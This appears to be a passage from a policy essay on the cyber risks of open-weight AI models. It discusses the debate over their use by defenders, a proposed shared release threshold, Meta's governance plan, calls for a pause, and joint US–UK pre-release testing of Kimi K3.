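Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's models, and he says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. He thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", and his organisation found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in its tests.

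*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art. He gave the warning three days after Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which competes with the models OpenAI sells.

The disagreement is partly about how quickly people can repair their systems. A browser maker with automatic updates can use an open model to find flaws and send out fixes within days or weeks. A hospital with old equipment may need months to install a fix, so it benefits less from the same model and more from a delay.

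Defenders came under heavy pressure in late October, when so many critical software flaws became public that people began to call the month "Black October". This led Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, to reconsider his position. He read reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working. That may be right, because defenders can start fixing a flaw once they know about it. The number of disclosed flaws is therefore weak evidence of which side is gaining. Better evidence would be how often attackers use flaws before organisations have installed the fixes, and whether they used open models to do it.

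### Could developers share a threshold?

A shared threshold would solve the problem of two companies citing each other if every leading developer accepted it. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that make formidable open-weight systems. If those seven and one American company each had an independent 90% chance of withholding a particular kind of dangerous model, the chance that all eight would withhold it would be 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

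Zuckerberg encourages other labs to copy Meta's plan to have independent directors approve its safety criteria and review each release against them. He thinks an industry-wide version would help. But he does not suggest a common limit, so companies could adopt the same process and still set very different thresholds.

Tse and colleagues suggest basing the scrutiny of an open model on how it compares with the best closed models. Open models that exceed them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One advantage of the proposal is that Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer, helped write it. But the closed frontier is another moving baseline. Every measurement in the table above puts open models behind closed ones, so no open model would currently get the strictest treatment, even if it had become very dangerous.

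Replying to Zuckerberg's essay, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called on governments to "facilitate a pause on advanced AI development" (Fortune, 2026). A pause would remove the excuse that a rival is about to release, but governments would have to agree on it and check that companies complied. The White House's voluntary framework is far more modest, covering reviews of some closed models for hacking risk and reportedly leaving out open models.

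Governments have already shown that they can jointly test an open model before its weights are released. The British and American institutes published their results on Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They could have set a limit in advance, for example that a model should run its own code on no more than five of the 41 Chrome targets, and K3 would have stayed within it. If K3 had exceeded the limit, they would have needed the Chinese government to stop the release. China's proposed export licences could let it do that, although under the draft, failing a hacking test would not by itself block a licence.
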